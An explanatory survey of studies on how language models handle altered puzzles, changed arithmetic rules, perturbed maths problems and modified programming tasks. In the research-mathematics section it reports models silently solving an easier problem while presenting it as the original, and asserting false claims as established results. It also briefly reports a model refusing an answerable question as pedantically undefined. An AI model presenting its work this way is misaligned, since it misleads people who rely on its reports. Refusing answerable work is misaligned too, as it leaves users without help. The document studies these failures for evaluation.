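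Models don't always favor the original solution to a published puzzle that has been altered. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from logic grid puzzles, in which the solver works out, for example, who lives in which house. The original solution still fits the remaining clues, but so do others. When two models gave the same solution, it was the original one only 32–37% of the time, less than the 42% expected from random choice. The study did not establish whether the models had seen these puzzles in training. Even if they had, a single grid puzzle is far less famous than the riddle about the lions, so the models are unlikely to have learned a strong preference for its solution.

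### Should you walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026 a question about a car wash spread on social media. If you want your car washed and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk there or drive? The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but most models answered that you should walk.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question ten times each for Opper, which runs a gateway to many language models. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave the correct answer, "drive", every time, and 33 never did. GPT-5 gave it seven times out of ten. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% said "drive".

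The car wash problem draws on the familiar advice to walk short distances rather than on a famous puzzle, so it isn't strictly an altered problem. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly this advice influences seven openly available models by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. It compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

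The models' preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop, and the car wash only shifted it towards driving by a roughly constant amount. If the models had accounted for the need to bring the car, distance wouldn't have mattered for the car wash. Six of the models recommended walking at short range and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, always recommended driving, but mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

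A correct answer to the car-wash question may not show that the model took the car into account. Li and colleagues suggest also asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking is fine. They wrote 100 such pairs, in which a small edit removes a hidden requirement. In one pair, a lamp replaces a couch that is too heavy to carry home.

| | Meets the requirement when it applies | Acts on it when it doesn't apply |
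|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect if you only ask the questions with a hidden requirement, but it also recommended the cautious option in 18% of the cases that didn't need it. The models were weakest on requirements like the car wash's, where something has to be physically present. GPT-5.4 got those right only 47% of the time. (The human scores are somewhat flattering, because the same people's judgements decided which pairs to keep.)

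*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 1,145 everyday requests that rest on something impossible, such as filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and declined to go along with the request in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. In another 21.7% of cases, GPT-5.5 recognised the problem but went along with the request. The benchmark kept only requests that a strong model had already failed, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

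### Prompts that help, and what they cost

The stricter prompt in the table of 149 variants tells a model to read the puzzle twice, list what it states, work step by step and check the result against the question. It also forbids memorised solutions and "standard" interpretations that the puzzle doesn't state. The five open models each solved 7 to 15 more variants with this prompt. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report an improvement of about 10% for the closed models. They also say that the instructions and prohibitions worked better together than separately, but they don't give separate scores. A ban on standard interpretations could lower accuracy on the original puzzles, where the standard interpretation is right.

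Changing the prompt can produce larger gains on a single question. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times with each of several prompts. The model never gave the correct answer, "drive", when it received the question alone. Adding facts about the user, including where the car was parked, raised the rate to 30%. Asking the model instead to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised the rate to 85%, and combining the two raised it to 95%.

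The same four-part instruction can be much less effective inside a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with the instruction alone. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one such prompt and six of 20 with another.

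Li and colleagues used paired questions to measure whether three prompts made four models better at telling when a hidden requirement applied. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model gave a reliable improvement, of about 4 percentage points. They also tried a fourth prompt, instructing models to imagine that the most important resource was missing. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 acted on absent requirements 31 percentage points more often. Its accuracy on requirements that did apply hardly changed, so a test with only car-wash questions would have missed the harm.

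### The car-wash question becomes a canonical problem

Newer models answer correctly. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 both said "drive" in an undated poll by Opper. Some smaller models still fail. In another undated Opper poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models said "walk" and 12 said "drive".

Claude Fable 5 correctly explained that the car has to be at the car wash, but it also called the question "a classic trick question". After months of posts, articles and papers, "drive" is now the standard answer, and a model can recall it. The gift-card question is now the altered version, and a model that answers "drive" to it is probably recalling the answer to the car-wash question.

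## Mathematics problems with changed rules or conditions

In arithmetic, researchers can change the rules of the calculation itself, whereas in a riddle they change one detail of a story. They also know exactly which answer the old rules would give.

### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took eleven tasks that language models did well and changed a condition that people normally take for granted. For example, they asked whether chess openings were legal with the knights and bishops swapped, and where to put the fingers for a chord on a retuned guitar. They called these counterfactual tasks. The simplest was adding two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 11 or 16.

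Base 9 has no digit 9, and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. Take 45 + 37, which is 82 in base 10. In base 9, 5 + 7 makes twelve, which is one nine and three units, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 83. Converting everything to ordinary numbers confirms it:

$$45_9+37_9=41+34=75=8\times9+3=83_9.$$

A model that ignores the new base answers 82. (Only sums with a carry can expose this, since 23 + 14 is 37 in both bases.)

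A model might answer 82 because it missed the instruction about the base. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues described the base in the same words but asked only for the next number, which is easier than adding. The number after 28 is 30 in base 9 and 29 in base 10. A model that gives 30 but still gets the sums wrong has at least a surface understanding of the base, so its errors come from the addition.

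Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2, all from 2023 or earlier. On most of the changed tasks, the models did better than guessing but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions. The researchers concluded that the models' skills depended partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions, such as carrying at ten. They scored only whether an answer was right in the new base, so a model that gives the base-ten answer, 82, gets the same mark as one that slips while carrying and answers 73.

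### Arithmetic in which plus means times

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) counts two kinds of mistake separately. The researchers took calculations such as 15 + 4 from school word problems and applied one of nine rule changes. For example, if the plus sign now means multiplication, the answer to 123 + 10 is 1,230. A model that answers 133 makes a reversion error, because 133 is right in ordinary arithmetic but wrong under the new rule. They call an answer that is wrong under both rules, such as 1,130, a novel error.

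Sometimes the old and new rules give the same answer. For example, one of the benchmark's nine changes swaps two digits, say 1 and 2, in the question and again in the result. Then 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20 = 233, which turns back into 133, the ordinary answer. Across all nine changes, the two answers match in 400 of 2,025 questions, or 19.8%. A model that ignores every new rule therefore scores 19.8%, and one that follows every rule perfectly agrees with ordinary arithmetic equally often. Only agreement above that level is a sign of recall. The level varies by rule, from zero when the rule negates every result to 65% when it rotates the digits of each number, because a rotation can leave a number unchanged, as when 52 is rotated by two places.

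The prompt states the rule in one version of the test and gives solved examples in the other, so that the model has to infer the rule. The table gives the accuracy with examples only. Qwen2.5 is a family of open models, and the number after the name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | No examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.9% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
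| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0% | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19.7% | 42.3% | 51.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 40.9% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.7% | 83.8% | 87.7% |

In the first column, the models have seen neither a rule nor an example, so ordinary arithmetic is their best guess and using it is not a failing. The 1.5B model stays at chance however many examples it gets. Larger models learn from the examples, although the 72B model does slightly worse than the 32B one.

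With 64 examples, Qwen2.5 14B got 45.2% of all questions right. It gave the ordinary answer to 14.5% of the questions where that answer was wrong, so only about a fifth to a third of its remaining errors were reversions. Some of the other answers marked wrong were reasonable, because a few examples often fit several rules. When O'Brien and colleagues gave credit for any rule that fitted the examples, GPT-5's accuracy with a single example rose by 59 points.

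Finding the rule from examples is also harder for most models than following a stated rule. Qwen2.5 72B scored 81.7% when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples, compared with 51.3% with 512 examples and no stated rule. The exception is a rule that converts the result to another base, where the model got only 43.6% of questions right even with the base stated and 512 examples. Working in an unfamiliar base is evidently hard in itself, so some of the errors that Wu and colleagues found in 2023 probably came from this difficulty rather than from habit.

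The best evidence for a strong prior comes from a control variant in which O'Brien and colleagues replaced the redefined symbols with letters. For example, they wrote 5 A 4 = 20 instead of using a plus sign to mean multiplication, as in 5 + 4 = 20. The model has to infer the same operation in both cases, but the letter has no earlier meaning to interfere. Qwen2.5 72B could clearly work out what the letters meant, but it mostly failed to do so with the familiar symbols. With eight examples, it scored 96.4% on the letters and 28.8% on the familiar symbols. With 512 examples, it scored 99.6% and 44.5%.

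Extra training in mathematics didn't help. A version of Qwen2.5 7B that specialises in mathematics scored 25.3% with eight examples, below the general model's 29.1%.

### Competition problems whose original method fails

Problems with changed conditions are closer to what a student or an engineer might ask than problems that give the plus sign a new meaning. *MATH-Perturb*, the source of the round-table problem, starts from 279 of the hardest problems in a collection from American high-school competitions. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem, one with a simple change, usually to a number, and one with a hard change that makes the original method fail with as little rewording as possible.

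Huang and colleagues tested 18 models. These are the results for five of them.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The strongest models scored almost as well on problems with simple changes as on the originals, so they had not just memorised the final answers. Their scores fell by 14 to 16 points on problems with hard changes, though part of that drop comes from the added difficulty.

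One item shows how awkward it can be to separate difficulty from recall. The brackets $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ mean rounding down, and the original problem asks for all integers $n$ with

$$\lfloor n^2/4\rfloor-\lfloor n/2\rfloor^2=2.$$

The left side is 0 when $n$ is even. When $n=2m+1$ it equals $m$, so $m=2$ and the only solution is 5. The altered problem asks for the smallest integer $n$ with

$$\lfloor n^2/9\rfloor-\lfloor n/3\rfloor^2=2.$$

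The cases now depend on the remainder when $n$ is divided by 3, not on whether $n$ is odd or even. If the remainder is 0, the left side is 0. If $n=3k+1$, the left side is $\lfloor(6k+1)/9\rfloor$, which equals 2 only for $k=3$ and $k=4$. If $n=3k+2$, it is $\lfloor(12k+4)/9\rfloor$, which jumps from 1 to 3 and never equals 2. The solutions are 10 and 13, so the smallest is 10.

OpenAI's o1-mini did all of this correctly but then answered "10 and 13". It made this mistake in five of twenty attempts and was right in the other fifteen. Huang and colleagues attribute the mistake to the model's memory of the original problem, which asks for all the values. That is plausible, though anyone who has just solved an equation may list the solutions out of habit. A canonical-answer rate would not count this error, because the canonical answer is 5.

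The same thing happens across the benchmark. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard changes repeated the original answer. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to some kind of memorisation. These samples are too small to show that the models differ. If the 40% held for all of o1-mini's 60 or so errors, memorisation would have lowered its score by about 9 points, and difficulty would account for much of the rest of its drop.

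Huang and colleagues also placed the original problem and its solution in the prompt. For large models, this fixed 24–40% of their earlier errors on the hard versions. It also caused new errors on problems the models had previously got right, equal in number to 18–40% of the earlier errors. The two effects nearly cancelled, so most models gained less than 5 points. The new errors are good evidence that a familiar solution can mislead a model, because the researchers added that solution themselves.

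### School problems with one phrase changed

Changing a problem adds little difficulty in RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark that Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Recitation over Reasoning*. It contains 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems. Annotators collected brain teasers and children's puzzles from the internet, then changed a phrase in each so that solving it needed a completely different idea. They were not allowed to change only the numbers.

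In one problem, a boat's speed in still water is 15 km/h and the current flows at 3 km/h. The boat sails downstream from A to B in 8 hours. How long does the return trip take? Downstream the boat moves at 18 km/h, so the distance is 144 km. Upstream it moves at 12 km/h, so the return trip takes 12 hours.

In the altered version, the boat spends the 8 hours *drifting* from A to B. A drifting boat moves at the speed of the current, so the distance is 3 × 8 = 24 km, and the return takes 24/12 = 2 hours. This is no harder than the original problem, but OpenAI's o1 gave the original's answer of 12 hours, using 18 km/h for the drifting boat. It made the same mistake when the problem said "floating". It recognized the change when the problem used both words together, so it had the relevant knowledge about drifting and had failed to apply it.

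The table shows how often five models answered the text problems correctly, averaged over five attempts. In the last column, the prompt also stated that the problem was correct and told the model to follow the literal wording.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, literal wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| o3-mini | 86.0% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
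| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

The average drop across all the models was 52 points, far more than in *MATH-Perturb*. Repeated attempts helped only a little, and o1 failed all five attempts on 57% of the altered problems.

The last column tests whether the models took the changed phrase for a misprint and answered the question they thought the user meant. Such misreadings may explain 11 points of o1's drop and fewer than 4 points of DeepSeek-R1's. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the *original* problems from 82% to 44%, in part because its answers became pedantic. When asked whether a coin game was fair, it refused to answer because the problem had not defined "fair".

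Some of the errors come from a more general habit of assuming that every problem has a solution. The altered set includes 32 problems with no solution, such as finding a ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance. None of the nine leading models in the main comparison recognised more than 15% of these as unsolvable, and DeepSeek-R1 recognised 3%. A model with this habit will fail on these problems even if it has never seen the originals. But leaving them out would raise o1's score only to about 34%, so the habit explains little of the overall drop.

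RoR-Bench doesn't report how often the wrong answers were the canonical ones, so the 52 points don't measure how often models gave the canonical answer. GPT-4o, which marked the responses, had a related weakness. Yan and colleagues had to instruct it not to question the answer key, because otherwise it disputed the altered problem instead of marking the response wrong.

### Whether the gap has closed

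There appears to be no published re-run of *MATH-Perturb* or RoR-Bench on the leading models of 2026. The drop in *MATH-Perturb* would almost certainly be smaller now, because school competition problems with an extra case or two are no longer difficult for these models. In a September 2026 re-run of *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of 100 research-level questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 91 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85. But a model could do well on hard problems and still fail to notice that a boat is drifting.

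The closest recent studies mostly change something other than a problem's conditions. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) distorts the presentation of problems from a well-known American competition in 13 ways but keeps their conditions the same. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6 and by about half for some smaller open models. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) does change conditions in one kind of rewrite, which adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the right response is to say there is no solution. However, it classifies a model's success on a problem as "spurious" based on the model's worst result across seven kinds of rewrite, including one that only adds typing errors.

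The gap on school mathematics has probably narrowed a great deal for models that reason at length, but the evidence is indirect and nobody seems to have measured the gap itself. Strong models in 2026 solved nearly all of the physics problems whose textbook formula no longer applied when they used extended reasoning. Some of the leading models still failed most altered riddles when they answered without it.

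### Research questions that turn into solved ones

Changed problems arise naturally in research, where a new question often differs from a solved one by a single condition.

For *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians contributed ten questions from their own work whose answers they had not yet published. In February 2026 they gave the questions to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think and commented on the best attempts. The models gave essentially correct answers to two of the ten. In several others, they moved towards a known result.

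Lauren Williams asked for a Markov chain (a random process that moves between states) that spends a prescribed share of its time in each state, where a family of "interpolation" polynomials gives the shares. A common response used the ordinary versions of these polynomials instead. Williams co-wrote a published solution to the problem with the ordinary polynomials.

Paul Nelson asked whether a single function $W$ works for every object $\pi$ of a certain kind. In some attempts, the model built a different $W$ for each $\pi$, which doesn't show that one $W$ works for all of them. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no single whole number is larger than all the others. Nelson notes that the problem is much easier, and its solution well known, if $W$ can depend on $\pi$. Some of these attempts included a statement that they solved a weaker problem, but others did not.

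Martin Hairer asked whether the $\Phi^4$ measure, a probability distribution over random fields, is equivalent in three dimensions to the same measure after a smooth shift. Two distributions are equivalent if the same events have probability zero under both. The answer is no. The canonical version of the question is in two dimensions, where the $\Phi^4$ measure is equivalent to a simpler distribution called the free field. Some attempts assumed that this equivalence also holds in three dimensions, which is false, and reached the wrong answer by valid reasoning from that assumption.

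Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted these comments into four types of failure. Two of them are close to recall. "Silent problem reformulation" means solving a related, easier problem and presenting it as the original. "Premise smuggling" means asserting a claim the proof depends on as though it were background knowledge, without proving or citing it. The other two are invented citations and local arguments that don't fit together.

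They then audited eight new proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, wrote for three of the questions. All eight failed, and each contained a smuggled premise. One of the three attempts at Hairer's question stated the false equivalence with the free field and added, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." An attempt at Nelson's question applied a real theorem about an integral but ignored the extra factor in the integrand that the question was about.

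The audit's result of eight out of eight doesn't show how common the failure is. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee picked the three questions because the mathematicians' comments had already described smuggled premises or invented citations there. One reader judged the proofs, and nobody checked those judgements independently. The audit itself found no silent reformulations, so the evidence for those comes from the mathematicians' comments on the stronger models.

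The cause is uncertain too. Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't solve any of these questions, and a model that is stuck may fall back on the nearest known result. The boat problem is better evidence of recall, since o1 could solve it. The research cases also show that a replaced problem can be very hard to spot. An automatic search for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" found the unjustified premise in only four of the eight proofs. It missed the others because they applied a familiar result in the wrong setting without using such a phrase.

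Stronger systems do the same. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) reports on 39 solutions to ten new problems, from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems built by academic teams. For seven of the problems, at least one system gave a solution that passed. The expert referees repeatedly complained that solutions explained routine steps in meticulous detail but skipped over the hardest ones, sometimes with a reference to "standard arguments".

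Sometimes using the known argument worked. Three of the four systems solved a geometry problem by adapting the proof of a similar result that the problem's author had published. Several of the solutions followed the published proof almost line by line, even using the same diagram labels, without citing it.

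## Programming problems whose known algorithm no longer works

You can check whether the known method still solves an altered programming problem by running the old program. AlgoBench, a benchmark from July 2026, uses this check to build altered problems automatically. It starts from programming contests, in which a submitted program must produce the right output for hidden test inputs within a time limit.

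### How AlgoBench alters a contest problem

Each altered problem is a contest problem with a known solution, changed by one of ten rules. One rule makes the input so large that the old algorithm is too slow. Another lets the data change between questions. A third adds a condition that makes a greedy algorithm fail, because such an algorithm takes the best-looking option at each step without revising earlier choices.

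A candidate must then pass four checks:

- The old solution fails. It gives a wrong output, runs out of time or uses too much memory on at least one kind of test.
- A new solution works. Its output matches that of a slow but reliable program on at least 1,000 small random inputs.
- The text isn't a close paraphrase of the original, and the problem needs a different algorithm or running time.
- The new solution is fast enough. A program inspects its loops and data structures, then times it on inputs of about 1,000 to 32,000 items.

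Of 1,212 candidates, 598 passed. The first check matters most for studying recall. When the researchers left it out, the old solution still worked on 38.7% of the accepted problems, compared with 3.2% for the full procedure. (It's unclear why that second figure isn't zero.)

The textbook answer to these problems is an algorithm. Reusing it on a changed problem can be an error even if every output would eventually be right, because a contest program fails if it takes too long to run.

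### Range sums on a list that changes

One original problem gives a list of up to 100,000 numbers and asks up to 100,000 questions of the form "What do the numbers from position $l$ to position $r$ add up to?" The standard solution is prefix sums, which means storing the running totals. For the list

$$3,\;1,\;4,\;1,\;5,\;9,\;2,\;6$$

the running totals are 3, 4, 8, 9, 14, 23, 25 and 31. Positions 3 to 6 therefore add up to 23 − 4 = 19. After one pass through the list, every question takes a single subtraction.

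Now suppose the list can change between questions, and somebody adds 10 to the second number. The first four numbers then add up to 19, but their stored total is still 9. The program must correct seven of the eight stored totals.

A segment tree avoids most of this work by storing the totals of blocks of one, two, four and eight numbers. The second number belongs to only four blocks, so the update changes four totals. To add up the numbers in positions 3 to 6, the program adds the totals of two blocks of two: 5 + 14 = 19.

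The difference is enormous on a long list. The table shows the work for 200,000 numbers, with 100,000 updates and 100,000 questions.

| | Steps per update | Steps per question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | up to 200,000 | 1 | up to 20 billion |
| Segment tree | 19 | at most 34 | at most 5.3 million |

In AlgoBench's own version, each update adds a number to every value in a range, and each query returns the largest value in a range. Subtracting two running totals gives a sum, not a maximum, so the old program is wrong as well as slow. A segment tree still works if it stores each block's maximum and records the additions it hasn't yet passed down to smaller blocks.

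### Two figures for the fall in accuracy

The AlgoBench paper reports two different drops in pass@1 for the same five models. In the main results, the average falls from 85.1% to 53.6%, a drop of 31.6 points when calculated from the unrounded averages. In the discussion, the drop is 16.0 points, a figure that comes from a pilot set of 11 problems.

| Model | Original | Altered | Original (pilot) | Altered (pilot) |
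|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 92.3% | 44.3% | 81.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 50.0% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.5% | 55.8% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 45.0% | 81.8% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0% | 72.7% | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| **Average of these five** | 85.1% | 53.6% | 81.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.3% | 55.8% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.5% | 56.5% | | |

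Each pilot problem counts for 9 points, so the 16.0 is very imprecise. The main figure is probably the better estimate, but Llama's scores are identical in both halves of the table, which suggests that the main results include some numbers from the pilot.

The two newer models did no better than the older ones, and their scores fell by 33.3 points on average. But GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and several stronger models have come out since.

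Many of the altered problems are also harder, so neither figure measures recall. Once altered, four of the 11 pilot problems need an algorithm from a quite different family. GPT-4o mini solved all four originals but only one of the altered versions. Its score didn't change on the four problems that need a related algorithm.

GPT-4o's score on original problems fell from 82.4% for those published in 2020 to 63.8% for those from 2024, while its score on the altered versions fell only from 44.2% to 40.7%. Exposure to the older problems may have raised its scores on them. But *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues, 2026) gives September 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data. If that is right for the version tested here, GPT-4o had never seen the 2024 problems, so remembered solutions to them can't explain why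 it scored 23 points lower on the altered versions. It could still have defaulted to a standard algorithm, or found the altered problems too hard.

### A control for wording and difficulty

AlgoBench has no control variants of equal difficulty. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closer to providing such controls in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*. They changed one piece of logic in each of 1,518 short Python tasks from two benchmarks, MBPP+ and the harder BigCodeBench. One original task asks for a number in binary, so 8 becomes 1000. The altered task asks for the binary digits in reverse order, so 8 becomes 0001. The largest Qwen2.5-Coder model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, solved the original task but failed the altered one.

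Four experienced programmers compared each pair. They judged the difficulty similar for 91% of the MBPP+ pairs and 79% of the BigCodeBench pairs. In the remaining pairs, the changed task was about as likely to be easier as harder. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model reword the original tasks without changing their meaning.

| | Relative drop after rewording | Relative drop after changing the logic |
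|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 0% | 11.8% |
| BigCodeBench | 5.4% | 45.9% |

These are averages for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. The largest of them showed no drop on MBPP+, scoring 75.1% on the original tasks and 77.3% on the altered ones. On BigCodeBench, its score still fell from 44.0% to 27.0%.

New wording and greater difficulty therefore can't explain most of the drop on BigCodeBench. Recall is a plausible explanation, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the models had seen the tasks in training. The similarity between the models' programs and the original solutions on BigCodeBench averaged only about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models were not usually copying entire solutions.

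### TrapRate and what it counts

AlgoBench measures reuse directly with TrapRate, the share of incorrect submissions that use the old algorithm. The count of reversion errors in *MATHEMAGIC* is also limited to wrong answers, unlike a canonical-answer rate.

The table gives the TrapRate for three prompts. The plain prompt asks only for a program. The second asks the model to reason step by step first, and the third supplies the most similar original problem with its solution.

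| Model | TrapRate, plain | TrapRate, step by step | TrapRate, original supplied | pass@1, plain | pass@1, original supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18.2% | 18.2% | 15.2% | 44.3% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o | 19.7% | 25.5% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7% | 0.0% | 12.1% | 55.8% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6% | 14.5% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 72.7% | 54.5% |
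| GPT-5.4 | 19.2% | 18.1% | 27.5% | 55.8% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.8% | 9.2% | 17.7% | 56.5% | 72.1% |

With the plain prompt, the old algorithm apparently accounts for less than a quarter of any model's failures. But the researchers read 400 of GPT-4o's failed submissions to the same prompt and found the old algorithm in 42.3% of them. Another 21.8% had a relevant idea but were too slow, and only 9.0% had ordinary bugs.

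The 19.7% and the 42.3% can't both be shares of GPT-4o's failures. They would be roughly consistent if the table counted all submissions, because GPT-4o failed half of the time and 42.3% of half is about 21%, close to 19.7%. In that case, reusing the old algorithm is a much more common cause of failure than the table suggests. Even then, a model may do this because it doesn't know a better algorithm, as some models did with the physics formulas.

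### What happens when the model sees the original problem

Supplying the original solution improved pass@1 for six of the seven models. But it also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's TrapRate from 3.6% to 30.0%, even though the model was told not to copy that solution and asked whether it still applied.

The rise for GPT-5.4 is harder to interpret because it depends on whether TrapRate is a share of failures. If it is, the old algorithm appeared in about 8.5% of all the model's submissions before and 8.1% after, and TrapRate rose because the model made fewer mistakes of other kinds. Gemini reused the old algorithm more often on either reading. The same calculation gives an increase from 2% of all its submissions to 11%.

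If the prompt contains a complete program for a very similar problem, the model is more likely to write that program again, regardless of what it memorized in training. Much smaller cues can have this effect. In *The Invisible Lottery* (2026), models wrote programs that save intermediate results for reuse. Adding the line "import functools", which loads a standard Python toolkit, raised the share that used one style from 17.1% to 82.9%. This does no harm when both styles work, but on an altered problem the cue favors an algorithm that fails.

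Supplied examples are more useful when the problems haven't been altered. Baggio and colleagues gave six older models 81 ordinary contest problems, with up to three similar solved problems for each. Average pass@1 rose from 17.9% to 20.4%, or 12 more correct programs out of 486. DeepSeek-R1's contest rating rose sharply on number theory but fell on data structures and combinatorics. Helpful examples are hard to find because problems with similar stories can need different algorithms, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out. That study chose examples by their solutions instead of their wording.

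A model that first identifies what has changed should be less likely to reuse the old algorithm, because it has a reason to reject that algorithm before it starts writing. With 200,000 numbers and 200,000 operations, for example, a method that goes through the whole list each time needs 40 billion steps. Calculating this shows that rebuilding the running totals after every update would be too slow.

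AlgoBench's step-by-step prompt begins by asking which constraint determines the running time. It reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's TrapRate from 22.7% to zero, but GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama reused the old algorithm more often with it. A "skill-guided" prompt reduced GPT-4o mini's rate from 18.2% to 11.8% and was also the best of the prompts for GPT-4o. However, with the version printed in the paper's appendix, a model no longer needs to notice the change for itself, because the prompt states the required running time, names the expected kind of algorithm and lists algorithms to avoid.

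### The greedy knapsack that passed every test

In a knapsack problem, you choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Suppose the bag holds 10 kg, and you have one 6 kg item worth £66 and two 5 kg items worth £50 each. A greedy algorithm first takes the item with the highest value per kilogram, which is the £66 one, and then nothing else fits. Taking the other two would have given £100.

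In the knapsack problem, the greedy method is correct if you can cut items into pieces, but whole items need dynamic programming, which builds up the best value for each possible weight. On one of AlgoBench's knapsack problems, the models used an invalid greedy method and still passed every test, for a pass@1 of 100%. They scored zero on the separate check for the required algorithm.

So the tests can't have included a case like the one above. It is also unclear how the item passed the first of the four checks. If the greedy method was the old solution, it should have failed there. Perhaps the models wrote a different greedy method, or the check used different tests from the marking.

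All five models got credit for this item. Removing that credit would lower their average on the altered problems from 65.4% to about 56%, making the drop from the original problems 25 points instead of 16. TrapRate does not capture this error because it covers only submissions that fail.

Better tests are possible. *AutoCode* (2025), a system in which language models write contest problems, produced tests that agreed with official verdicts nearly 99% of the time, compared with less than 81% for an earlier method. AlgoBench already compares its own new solutions with a slow, reliable program on small random inputs. Running the models' submissions on the same inputs would probably have exposed the greedy method.

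### Industrial planning problems

Companies use optimisation software to plan deliveries, factory shifts and power supplies. Someone first has to turn a description of the business into an optimisation model, which lists the decisions to make, the limits on them and the quantity to maximise or minimise. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang et al., 2026) argues that language models often do this by matching the description to a textbook template. As evidence, it cites systems that scored 80–95% on standard benchmarks and almost nothing on industrial problems.

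Those results come from *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces MIPLIB-NL, a benchmark of 223 problems. Experts took real planning models from an established public library and wrote a description of each in ordinary language. The table compares five systems on three standard benchmarks and on MIPLIB-NL.

| System | NL4Opt | NLP4LP | OptMATH | MIPLIB-NL |
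|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptMATH-Qwen2.5-32B | 79.4% | 92.1% | 35.5% | 5.5% |
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-32B | 87.9% | 98.3% | 36.7% | 1.4% |
| ORLM-Llama3-8B | 77.1% | 83.7% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 78.0% | 92.7% | 47.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 93.8% | 44.0% | 39.1% |

Only the five models with special training in optimisation, three of which are in the table, fell to between 0 and 5.5%. The nine general-purpose models scored between 21% and 39%. The specialised models also scored far below 80% on the harder standard sets, so some of their weakness was visible before they were tested on industrial problems.

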